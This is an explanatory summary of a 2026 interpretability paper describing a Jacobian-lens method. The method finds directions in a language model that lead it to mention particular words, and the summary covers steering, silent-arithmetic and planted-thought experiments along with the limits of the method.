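In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a method that averages derivatives of the language model itself. The researchers wanted to find internal directions that make the model likely to mention a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

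where h_ℓ,t is the internal vector for token t at layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector for the same or a later token t′. The average covers pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens.

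The researchers average Jacobians across prompts because a single prompt's Jacobian reflects both the model's general tendency to mention a concept and how it is using that concept in that prompt. Averaging keeps effects that are consistent across contexts, but effects that reverse between contexts can cancel out, as with the gradients of x1 · x2. This would be a drawback if the researchers wanted to find everything that influences the output, but they want only the consistent effects.

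The tests used prompts quite unlike ordinary training text. In one, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the internal component for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They made similar swaps across 14 categories, using items outside the model's ten most likely answers. The new item rose to the top five in 88% of trials.

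This is some of the clearest evidence that averaged local derivatives can predict the effects of changes in new contexts. Some success was to be expected, because the method selects directions by their average effect on words. A further experiment tested whether these directions were special. The researchers asked the model to tell them about a concept, made a vector for the concept from the model's internal state just before it answered, and split the vector into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The combination typically contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When they used each part for the exchange, scaled to the same size, the combination moved the new item into the top five in 59% of trials and the remainder did so in 5%.

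The lens also showed intermediate steps that the model did not write down. The researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. During the copying, the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

An average direction does not determine when the model will use it. In another test, the researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in it, and added the direction for "lightning" to its internal vectors for the user's message. The model used the word only at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. A rule such as "this direction makes the model mention lightning" therefore needs to specify what the model is doing at the time.

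The researchers call the set of vectors that a few lens directions can produce the *J-space*. It typically accounts for a small fraction of the variation in the model's internal vectors, and no more than 10% at any layer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens readings are mostly too noisy to interpret.
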